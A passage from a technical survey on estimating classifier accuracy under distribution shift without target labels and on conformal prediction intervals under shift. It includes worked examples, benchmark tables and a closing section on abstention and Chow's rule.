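A network's reliability can be estimated from its disagreement with a second network, as well as from its own confidence. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights or a different order of examples. They found that the share of unlabelled test inputs on which the two networks disagreed was close to their error rate. On three image benchmarks, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement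 rate.

This is surprising, because two networks could make identical errors and never disagree. Jiang and colleagues explained the match through calibration. For a given input, let *p*ₖ be the share of training runs that produce a network answering class *k*, and *q*ₖ the probability that class *k* is correct. Then

chance that two networks disagree = 1 − sum over *k* of *p*ₖ²

chance that one network is wrong = 1 − sum over *k* of *p*ₖ*q*ₖ

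Suppose 80% of the networks answer "cat" for certain pictures and 20% answer "dog". Two networks chosen at random disagree with probability 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 32%. If 80% of those pictures show cats and the rest show dogs, a single network is also wrong 32% of the time. If only half show cats, it is wrong 50% of the time, but the disagreement rate is still 32%. The disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate on average if the votes of many such networks are calibrated on the data being tested.

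Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that this makes the method circular, because confirming calibration on the target data requires labels, which would make the method unnecessary. They showed that the expected disagreement rate is the error rate predicted by the ensemble's probabilities, so the method has the same weakness as average confidence. They also found that ensembles are less calibrated the more their members disagree, even on source data, so the estimate is least reliable when it predicts a high error rate. Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about the circularity to the final version of their paper.

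In practice, the equality holds approximately under some shifts. Jiang and colleagues tested it on PACS, a benchmark with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, it held approximately except in the shifts from photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches and sketches to photographs. On Amazon reviews, Garg and colleagues found that estimates based on disagreement were off from the true accuracy by an average of 17.9 points, far more than estimates based on average confidence. Both networks in each pair started from the same pretrained language model, which probably made them agree too often.

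### Agreement-on-the-line

Disagreement may be more useful as a measure of change than as a direct estimate of error. For many shifts, a straight line on the probit scale relates models' source accuracy to their target accuracy, but fitting that line requires target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows nearly the same line, which a tester can fit without labels:

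1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled source data.
2. For every pair of networks, measure how often they agree on source inputs and on target inputs.
3. Convert the agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a line.
4. Apply that line to each network's source accuracy.

Suppose pairs of networks that agree on 84.1% of source inputs agree on 72.6% of target inputs, and pairs that agree on 97.7% of source inputs agree on 91.9% of target inputs. On the probit scale, the source agreement rates are 1 and 2 and the target rates are 0.6 and 1.4, so the line through these points has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2. A network with 93.3% source accuracy is at 1.5 on this scale. The line gives 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.0, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 84.1%.

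A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others on the target data. Baek and colleagues compared its average error, again in percentage points, with those of the ATC and average-confidence methods.

| Target data | R² of the agreement line | Agreement-on-the-line | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.51 |
| Satellite images from later years and other regions | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 |
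| Tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 |

The method's main advantage is that the tester can calculate the R² column without labels. In the last two rows, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, so a tester would have known to distrust the estimates. Neither ATC nor average confidence provides such a warning.

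The check relies on a pattern that Baek and colleagues observed across more than 20 benchmarks but did not derive from theory. The pattern appears to be specific to neural networks. For other models, such as random forests, agreement sometimes also followed a line, but its slope and intercept differed from those of the accuracy line. The method also needs at least three networks, though a developer with only one can use copies saved during its training. Estimates made this way were off by an average of 2.2 points on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 on the rebuilt ImageNet one.

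### Recalibrating confidence for the target data

If confidence-based estimates fail because calibration changes, a tester can try to recalibrate the confidence for the target distribution. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, do this with importance weights. Their method, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It is for two-class models on tabular data, and has three steps:

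1. Use a second classifier to estimate an importance weight for each labelled source example.
2. Fit a curve that turns the model's score into the probability of a positive label, using labelled source examples with those weights.
3. Apply the curve to the scores of the target inputs, and average the resulting chances that each prediction is right.

In the earlier example, a model made errors on 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, and the share of hard cases rose from 10% in the source data to 50% in the target. Suppose the model gives every case a confidence of 92.5%. It is then perfectly calibrated on the source data, so ordinary recalibration would change nothing, and average confidence would predict 92.5% accuracy on the target. The importance weights give the easy and hard groups equal total weight, so the weighted share of right answers at that confidence is 82.5%, the true target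 accuracy.

Importance weighting alone would give the same answer here. When scores vary, PAPE tends to be less noisy because it averages fitted probabilities over the target inputs, whereas importance weighting averages individual outcomes of 0 or 1. Białek and colleagues proved that PAPE's error in estimating accuracy is never larger than the remaining calibration error on the target distribution, but that calibration error is unknown without labels.

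They tested the method on 959 combinations of model and dataset from US census records, using data from one year to predict outcomes such as income and employment in later years. They estimated performance separately on batches of 2,000 people. The table gives the average error in standard errors. One standard error is the typical amount by which a score on 2,000 people varies by chance. Because of this variation, even someone who knew a model's exact underlying accuracy would have an average error of about 0.8 standard errors. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds.

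| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the old test score still holds | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| Recalibration without importance weights | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

ATC's estimates were hardly better than the old test score, although it had been the best method in Garg and colleagues' image experiments. PAPE's lead over plain importance weighting was small for accuracy and larger for F1. Three of PAPE's four developers work at NannyML, which sells model monitoring, so independent tests would be useful.

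Like importance weighting, PAPE fails under concept shift and for target inputs outside the source's range, and it works best with few input features. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) raises the further difficulty that a population and the quality of its data can change at the same time. If a hospital admits older patients and also starts recording their weight in different units, reweighting corrects only for the change in age.

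### An upper bound from a hostile critic

Some users would accept a pessimistic figure if they could be nearly certain that the true error was no worse. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, developed a bound of this kind. For a model and any other way of labelling the inputs, they define

disagreement discrepancy = disagreement rate on target inputs − disagreement rate on source inputs

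If the other labelling is the true one, disagreement is the same as error, so

target error = source error + disagreement discrepancy with the true labels

The true target labels are unknown, so the tester trains a critic, a simple classifier that agrees with the model as much as possible on source inputs and disagrees with it as much as possible on target inputs. The method assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. With *n* labelled source inputs and *m* unlabelled target inputs kept apart from the critic's training, it then follows from Hoeffding's inequality that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

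target error ≤ source test error + critic's measured discrepancy + √((*n* + 4*m*) × log(1/δ) / (2*nm*))

Suppose a model has a source error of 8%, and the best critic disagrees with it on 5% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 25 points. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 points, so the target error is at most 36.4%.

The total variation bound allows for any change of labels, while this one covers only labellings that a linear critic can represent. The critic's input can be either the model's internal features or its class scores. A critic that uses the scores can represent fewer labellings, so the bound is tighter.

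Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image benchmarks. The middle column shows how often the true error was no higher than the estimate.

| Method | True error within the estimate | Average absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.0% of shifts | 10.9 |
| ATC | 28.9% | 6.7 |
| Critic using class scores | 98.9% | 14.9 |
| Critic using internal features | 100% | 28.1 |

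ATC was not designed as a bound, but an estimator that erred equally often in both directions would score about 50%, so ATC was usually too optimistic. The critic's estimate was more than twice as far from the truth on average, but it was rarely too optimistic.

Rosenfeld and Garg could predict one kind of failure. Some training methods deliberately make a network's features similar on source and target data. This makes it hard for the critic to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it on target data, even if the model is wrong on the target data. For such networks, the bound from class scores held in only 75% of cases.

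### A benchmark of ten methods

Each of these methods did well in its developers' own tests, but those tests used different models and shifts. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. Some methods produce only a score that should rise with accuracy, so the benchmark uses rank correlation to measure how well each method orders the models by accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the predicted order matches the true order, 0 means the two are unrelated, and −1 means the order is fully reversed. The last column counts the methods with a correlation above 0.7.

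| Shift | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement-on-the-line | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNet, strongest corruptions | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 4 |
| Objects on new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Satellite images, new years and regions | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
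| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods worked on the corrupted CIFAR images, which earlier studies had used heavily. ATC exceeded 0.7 on 19 of the 29 datasets and agreement-on-the-line on 20, but the difference of confidences did so on only five. The results on new backgrounds show that accuracy can also be easy to predict under a natural shift. Yu, Li and colleagues suggest this is because changing the background mostly changes the inputs and leaves the relation between image and label intact.

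Every method had trouble with subpopulation shifts, where the test set is a group that was rare in training. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) had found in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* that combining confidence with how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the classes improves accuracy estimates. The combined measure they recommend, the nuclear norm, reached only 0.50 on blond men and 0.33 on the X-rays of ill women. These test sets also violate the assumption that good predictions are varied, because everyone in the first is blond and everyone in the second is ill.

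### Confident errors from a reversed cue

In the CelebA training photographs, most blond people are women and most men have dark hair, so a network trained to recognise blond hair can do well by recognising women. This spurious cue is misleading on a test set of blond men, and Yu, Li and colleagues report that networks tend to predict "not blond" with high confidence.

Confident errors make each kind of estimator overestimate accuracy, but for different reasons. They raise average confidence without raising accuracy. They add wrong answers above ATC's threshold without a matching increase in right answers below it. Networks that learned the same cue make the same errors, so they still agree.

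Spurious cues can even reverse a ranking of networks. Suppose one network relies heavily on the cue and classifies 30% of blond men correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Another relies on it less and classifies 60% correctly, with an average confidence of 80%. Average confidence ranks the worse network first. This is a likely reason for the negative correlations on chest X-rays, where the spurious cues are the patient's sex and race.

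To test this explanation, Yu, Li and colleagues ran five methods on single classes from PACS, which are subpopulations without a strong spurious cue. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, and ATC's was at least 0.73. This supports the explanation, although the comparison also changed the dataset and the kind of image. The CelebA test group has only 180 photographs, so sampling noise in the models' measured accuracies may account for some of the low correlation there.

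The problem matters in medicine, where a cue may be tied to one hospital's equipment or patients. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies how to choose among chest X-ray models without target labels, and still describes estimating performance on unlabelled data as an open problem.

### A foundation model as an outside reference

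A model that has learned a misleading cue cannot expose it through its own confidence, but a model with different training might. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, as this outside reference. They tried CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. Their method, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), works as follows:

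1. Run both models on the target images, and choose a temperature that brings the foundation model's probabilities as close as possible to those of the model under test.
2. For each image, average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Score each image by how well the tested model's probabilities match this average.
4. Choose a threshold on labelled source data as in ATC, and count the target images below it.

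Over 18 test settings, FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.53 percentage points, compared with 6.72 for the next best method and about 8.5 for ATC. It was the best in six of the 18 settings. Treating CLIP's answers as the true labels gave an error of 10.32 points, so combining the models was better than relying on CLIP alone.

Li and colleagues also replaced the foundation model's probabilities with random ones. The average error rose only to 8.10 points, still slightly below ATC's. The foundation model's probabilities therefore account for about 1.6 points of the improvement.

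Li and colleagues' results for the older methods differ sharply from those of Garg and colleagues. On shifted handwritten digits, Garg and colleagues had found an error of 3.5 points for ATC and 14.8 for average confidence, while Li and colleagues found 13.8 for the same version of ATC and 2.0 for average confidence. Li and colleagues used a different small network and included copies saved at several stages of training, which may explain the reversal. Baek and colleagues had already found that ATC is inaccurate for models with low target accuracy.

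FRAP assumes that the foundation model performs well on the target data. With CLIP as the reference, FRAP's error on digits was 12.4 points, several times that of average confidence. The method also relies on the two models making different mistakes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that its effectiveness depends on how well the foundation model generalises, and they leave open how to choose one for a new task.

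## Prediction intervals when calibration data do not match new data

An accuracy estimate describes a model's predictions as a whole, but a user may want a margin of error for a single prediction. A prediction interval gives a range, such as 19 to 41 minutes for a delivery. A classifier can instead give a prediction set, a list of labels that could be right. Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the intervals or sets, so 90% intervals should have 90% coverage.

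Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns any model's output into intervals or sets with guaranteed coverage. The guarantee requires the calibration data and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, which is always true of i.i.d. draws.

### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe split conformal prediction, the most widely used version:

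1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the model's prediction badly. For numerical predictions, this can be the absolute error.
2. Calculate the score for *n* labelled calibration examples that the model did not train on.
3. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold *q*, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up and α is the acceptable miss rate. If *k* is larger than *n*, *q* is infinite.
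4. For a new input, include every answer with a score of at most *q*.

Suppose a courier's model predicts delivery times, and its absolute errors on nine calibration deliveries are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 11 and 20 minutes. For 80% coverage, the margin is the eighth smallest error, because 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8. That error is 11 minutes, so a prediction of 30 minutes becomes an interval from 19 to 41 minutes. For 90% coverage, the margin is the ninth smallest error, 20 minutes. For 95% coverage, the rank is 9.5, which rounds up to 10, so nine calibration deliveries are too few to give a finite interval.

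For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability that the model gave the true class. If *q* is 0.85, the prediction set contains every class with a probability of at least 15%. If the model rates a photograph 60% cat, 25% fox, 10% dog and 5% wolf, the prediction set contains cat and fox.

Intervals of constant width are too wide for easy inputs and too narrow for hard ones. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) starts from a model that predicts a lower and an upper limit for each input. The score is how far the true value falls outside those limits, and it is negative if the value falls inside. CQR then moves both limits outwards by *q*, which widens the interval if the model's limits were too narrow. If they were too wide, *q* is negative and the interval shrinks.

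### Why exchangeability gives the guarantee

Assume that no two scores are equal. If the *n* calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1 among all the scores. The interval contains the true value exactly when the new score is at most *q*, the *k*-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score is among the *k* smallest of all *n* + 1. Therefore

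P(interval contains the true value) = *k* / (*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Rounding *k* up adds less than 1/(*n* + 1) to the coverage. In the delivery example, the probability is 8/10.

The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even random scores give valid prediction sets, though useless ones. The coverage probability is an average over all inputs, so a method can reach 90% by covering every easy case and missing every hard one, if hard cases make up a tenth of the data.

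The proof fails under shift because the new score's possible ranks are no longer equally likely. If errors are larger on the target data, the new score tends to rank high and exceeds *q* too often. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and a large calibration set gives 90% intervals, which extend 1.645 standard deviations either way. If the standard deviation doubles after deployment, coverage falls to 59%.

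### Weighting by the shift

Under covariate shift, importance weights can restore the guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, replaced the equal chances in the proof with chances proportional to the weights. If someone revealed all *n* + 1 examples without saying which was new, an example with a weight of 3 would be six times as likely to be the new one as an example with a weight of 0.5. The threshold is therefore a weighted quantile:

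share of example *i* = *w*ᵢ / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ + *w*(*x*))

Here *w*(*x*) is the weight of the new input. Its own share goes to an infinite score, because its true score is unknown.

Suppose 20% of the courier's source deliveries were rural, but 60% of new ones are. Rural deliveries then have a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and urban ones 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Suppose also that only the two largest calibration errors, 11 and 20 minutes, came from rural deliveries. For a new urban delivery, the weights add up to 10, so each urban error has a share of 5% and each rural one 30%. The cumulative share is 65% at 11 minutes and 95% at 20, so the 80% interval extends 20 minutes either way. For a new rural delivery, the weights add up to 12.5. The nine errors have only 76% of the total, and the infinite score has the remaining 24%. Two rural examples are therefore too few to support a finite 80% interval, and the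 infinite interval amounts to abstaining.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of values without a shift, but only 82.2% when they resampled the test data to create a shift. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from unlabelled inputs. Coverage varied more between trials than it had without a shift, because weighting reduced the effective sample size. The test was favourable because the data had only five input features and the shift had exactly the form that one of the two weight estimators assumed.

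According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Podkopaev and Ramdas developed the corresponding method for label shift. The guarantee holds when the weights are known, but *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that errors in estimated weights invalidate it for finite samples.

### A bound on lost coverage

If nobody can describe the shift well enough to calculate importance weights, it may still be possible to limit the damage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the user choose a fixed weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration example, for instance giving recent examples more weight. They proved that

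coverage ≥ 1 − α − (sum over *i* of *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ) / (1 + sum over *i* of *w*ᵢ)

where *d*ᵢ measures how much exchanging the new example with calibration example *i* would change the distribution of the scores. It is a total variation distance. If the data are exchangeable, every *d*ᵢ is zero and the weights cost no coverage. Because the distance concerns scores instead of inputs, the scanner mark in the earlier example would add nothing to it if the model ignored the mark.

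For independent examples, *d*ᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example *i* and the new example. Suppose the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 per time step, and each step into the past multiplies the weight by 0.99. The loss of coverage is then at most 2 × 0.0001 / (1 − 0.99), or two percentage points. After one abrupt change, the bound on the loss is 0.99 to the power of the number of steps since the change, which is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300. Smaller weights on old data would reduce the bound faster but widen the intervals; with all weights at zero, no coverage is lost but every interval is infinite.

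Barber and colleagues applied the method to electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of values, and weighting recent data more heavily raised this to 89.0%. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so the loss of coverage had come from the order of the data rather than another fault in the ordinary method.

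The bound guarantees little when the target distribution differs greatly from the source, and computing it requires distances that nobody knows in practice. Barber and colleagues expect users to choose weights based on a general idea of the shift, such as gradual drift.

### Correcting the intervals as labels arrive

If the true value becomes known after each prediction, a method can adjust its intervals without any model of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace α with a working miss rate *a*ₜ and update it at each step:

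*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ + γ × (α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and their step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a success raises it by 0.0005. The working rate therefore stays level when there is one miss for every nine successes.

The long-run guarantee has a short proof. If *a*ₜ falls below 0, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so the rate rises again. If it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Over *T* steps the rate changes by γ × (α*T* − number of misses), and since this change is limited, so is the difference between the actual and intended number of misses:

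|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (max(*a*₁, 1 − *a*₁) + γ) / (γ*T*)

With a starting value of *a*₁ = 0.1, the observed rate is guaranteed to be within 1.8 percentage points of the target after 10,000 predictions, for any data. After 1,000 predictions, it is only guaranteed to be within 18 points.

Gibbs and Candès replayed the 2020 US presidential election with about 3,000 counties reporting by time zone from east to west. Intervals with a fixed α fell well below 90% coverage whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive ones stayed near 90% throughout. They also tested daily stock volatility, where a fixed α failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis and the adaptive method did not. In the volatility tests, the adaptive method's coverage varied much more widely when the score was the plain error instead of the error relative to predicted volatility.

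*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because it concerns only the average over the stream. For 90% coverage, a method could satisfy it by giving infinite intervals nine times out of ten and empty ones the rest of the time. The update also needs a label at every step, so a hospital that learns a diagnosis months later could not use it as it stands. Gibbs and Candès left delayed and batched labels as open problems.

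### Unknown shifts and audited conformal prediction

A stronger guarantee needs some restriction on the shift. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* proves that no method whose intervals are always bounded can guarantee its coverage at every time step under an unknown shift, because the shift could move the true value outside any such interval.

Unlabelled target inputs do not solve the problem. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on target inputs labelled by the model itself. Their coverage bounds depend on how well the model performed on source data and on a limit to the shift, and the method produces larger sets. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, studied sets that must reach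 the required coverage in each class. They proved that two target distributions can produce identical unlabelled inputs but require different thresholds, so a method without target labels must make its sets needlessly large in one of the cases. Their own procedure, which uses target labels, needs at least 57 labelled examples per class to set finite thresholds for ten classes at 90% coverage and 95% confidence.

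In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) keep the old model unchanged and split a small labelled sample from the target into two parts. They use the first part to train an audit model to predict whether the old model is right about each example. They use the second to calibrate prediction sets based on the audit model's output. With two classes, the audit model's estimate replaces the old model's confidence. If the old model gives an image a 98% probability of showing a tumour, but the audit model estimates a 70% chance that this answer is right, the probabilities become 70% for a tumour and 30% for no tumour.

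The overall coverage guarantee comes from the second part of the sample, which is exchangeable with new target data, and ordinary split conformal prediction on the same sample would also have it. The audit model is meant to improve coverage on cases the old model handles badly. Zhou and colleagues tested this on Camelyon17, a benchmark of tumour images, using 200 to 2,000 labelled target images, with 90% of the target images from the training hospital and 10% from another. Every method reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of that on images where the old model was unreliable. Retraining the model produced overly large prediction sets. The audited versions had better coverage on the images where the old model was unreliable, with sets about as small as the ordinary ones.

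A second version guarantees coverage within groups defined by the audit model's score. If the groups are defined by the old model's true reliability instead, coverage can fall by up to (1 + α) × (share of inputs in the wrong group) / (size of the group). For 90% sets and a group containing 20% of inputs, an audit model that puts 2% of all inputs in the wrong group could lower coverage by up to 11 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues consider this dependence on the audit model the main limitation, since a good one is hard to train on very few labels. The guarantee also no longer holds if the data shift again after the labelled sample is taken.

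### Twelve methods on seven engineering datasets

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis tested how well prediction intervals perform when a developer has no labels for the target data (*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, October 2026). They ran 12 methods on seven public datasets, tuned every method on source data only, and set the nominal coverage of all intervals at 95%.

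They compared three degrees of shift. In distribution, they split the source data at random, except that all records of one jet engine stayed together. Under soft shift, the target data leaned towards one end of a variable such as temperature but still overlapped the source data. Hard shift was different for each dataset:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Source data | Target data under hard shift |
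|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days |
| Energy | Heating needs of buildings | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds |
| Naval | Wear in a ship's gas turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Jet engines | Remaining life | One type of fault | That fault and a new type |
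| Air quality | Carbon monoxide level | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 |

The first five require extrapolation because the target inputs lie outside the source range. The last two are mainly concept shifts, in which familiar sensor readings correspond to different true values.

The next table gives coverage averaged over the datasets. The worst subgroup is the part of the target data with the lowest coverage, such as one band of speeds. Width is the average interval width under hard shift, divided by the full range of true values.

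| Method | In distribution | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost (trees that predict a mean and spread) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
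| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted quantile trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Quantile neural network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| CQR | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted CQR, answered inputs only | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

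In distribution, the four conformal methods covered at least 0.946 of the values on every dataset, as the theory predicts. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that never abstain had average coverage between 0.40 and 0.75. Coverage averaged 0.46 under extrapolation and 0.81 under the two concept shifts. It fell most where the models' errors grew most. On the yacht data, the median method's error was 70 times as large as in distribution.

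The researchers found no systematic difference in the ranking of the methods under hard shift, but the test had little power with only seven datasets. They scored interval quality with the Winkler score, which adds the interval's width to a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. No method had the best score on more than two datasets.

### When weighted conformal prediction abstains

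Only weighted CQR could abstain, which it did by giving an infinite interval. Under hard shift, it abstained on 85% of inputs on average.

| Dataset | Abstains, soft shift | Abstains, hard shift | Coverage of answers, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 26% | 97% | 0.67 |
| Energy | 54% | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 0% | 95% | 0.93 |
| Yacht | 76% | 100% | – |
| Naval | 0% | 100% | – |
| Jet engines | 1% | 37% | 0.97 |
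| Air quality | 0% | 68% | 0.95 |

When the method answered, its coverage was near 0.95 on every dataset except Concrete, where it was 0.67, which lowered the average to 0.88. The Concrete figure is imprecise because the method answered only about eight inputs per run, but it shows that answers can be unreliable even when a method answers very rarely. Abstaining was appropriate on the extrapolation datasets because the calibration data contain no errors from the target range. On the other two datasets, the inputs overlap with the source data, so the method gives finite intervals, but their good coverage was partly luck because importance weights cannot correct a concept shift.

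Under soft shift, the method abstained because the effective sample size was small. It abstained on at most 1% of inputs for the four datasets with an effective sample size above 120, and on 76% for Yacht, where the effective sample size was seven. Better weights would not have reduced abstention, because on the six datasets where the researchers could calculate the exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of inputs with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones.

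### Three ways the intervals failed

Lawal and colleagues traced the failures under hard shift to three mechanisms. The first affects methods built on decision trees, which sort inputs into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and give one prediction for each group. Beyond the source range, the prediction and its interval stay constant while the true value keeps changing. In one run on the energy data, CQR predicted an average heating load of 22.8 at 40% glazing, the same as at 25%, when the true average was 25.4. The intervals from tree-based methods that never abstain contained 2% to 4% of the true energy values and none of the true yacht values. Conformal calibration could not fix this because it widened the intervals by an amount learned from data on which the predictions were still good.

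Gaussian processes, by contrast, produce intervals that widen with distance from the training data. The rate depends on the kernel, a function that sets how closely the values at two inputs are related. With the default kernel, the Gaussian process covered every value in the naval data, but its intervals were useless because they were twice as wide as the full range of values. Tuning on source data led to a different kernel, and coverage fell to 0.80. On the energy data, changing the kernel raised coverage from 0.08 to 0.48.

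Deep ensembles tended to give wider intervals where errors were larger (the median correlation between width and error was 0.65), but the intervals were still too narrow, with coverage of only 0.60. Multiplying all the widths by a factor fitted to target labels might correct the coverage. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted to source data would also work.

Leakage between training and calibration data can make conformal coverage fail even without a shift. When researchers put records of the same jet engine in both sets, split conformal prediction's coverage on new engines fell from 0.96 to 0.90. In the range of remaining life with the lowest coverage, it fell from 0.90 to 0.78. The intervals also became narrower, so they looked more precise.

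### Tuning on source data

The same lack of information affects the choice of settings. Lawal and colleagues tuned eight methods on each dataset in five runs, which gave 280 comparisons between tuned and default settings at each degree of shift. They checked whether the improvement in Winkler score on source validation data predicted the improvement on test data. The rank correlation was 0.33 in distribution, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. Under hard shift, the tuned settings beat the defaults in 49% of comparisons.

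Individual results still changed a great deal. The kernels chosen by tuning improved the conformal Gaussian process's Winkler score by 60% on the energy data but worsened it by 419% on the naval data. When a model must extrapolate, Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting results for several kernels or network designs, not just the one that did best on source data.

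## Abstaining when confidence is low

Giving an infinite interval is one way for a model to abstain. A classifier can do it more simply, by answering only when its confidence reaches a threshold and passing other cases to a person. A selective predictor is a model together with a rule that decides, for each input, whether the model answers. Its two basic measures are

answer rate = inputs answered / all inputs

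selective risk = errors on answered inputs / inputs answered

The research literature calls the answer rate "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of prediction intervals.

The ten labelled source predictions in the earlier example of average thresholded confidence (ATC) include three errors, so answering every input gives a risk of 30%. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the model answers eight inputs and gets one wrong, a selective risk of 12.5%. At 92%, it answers five and gets none wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers the selective risk, but raising it from 75% to 88% increases the risk to 16.7%, because the model drops two right answers and keeps the wrong one, which has higher confidence, leaving one error in six.

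### Chow's rule

The best threshold depends on the cost of abstaining. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*. If the model's top label is right with probability *p*, the expected cost of answering is 1 − *p*. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − *p* > *c*, so the model should

abstain if *p* < 1 − *c*

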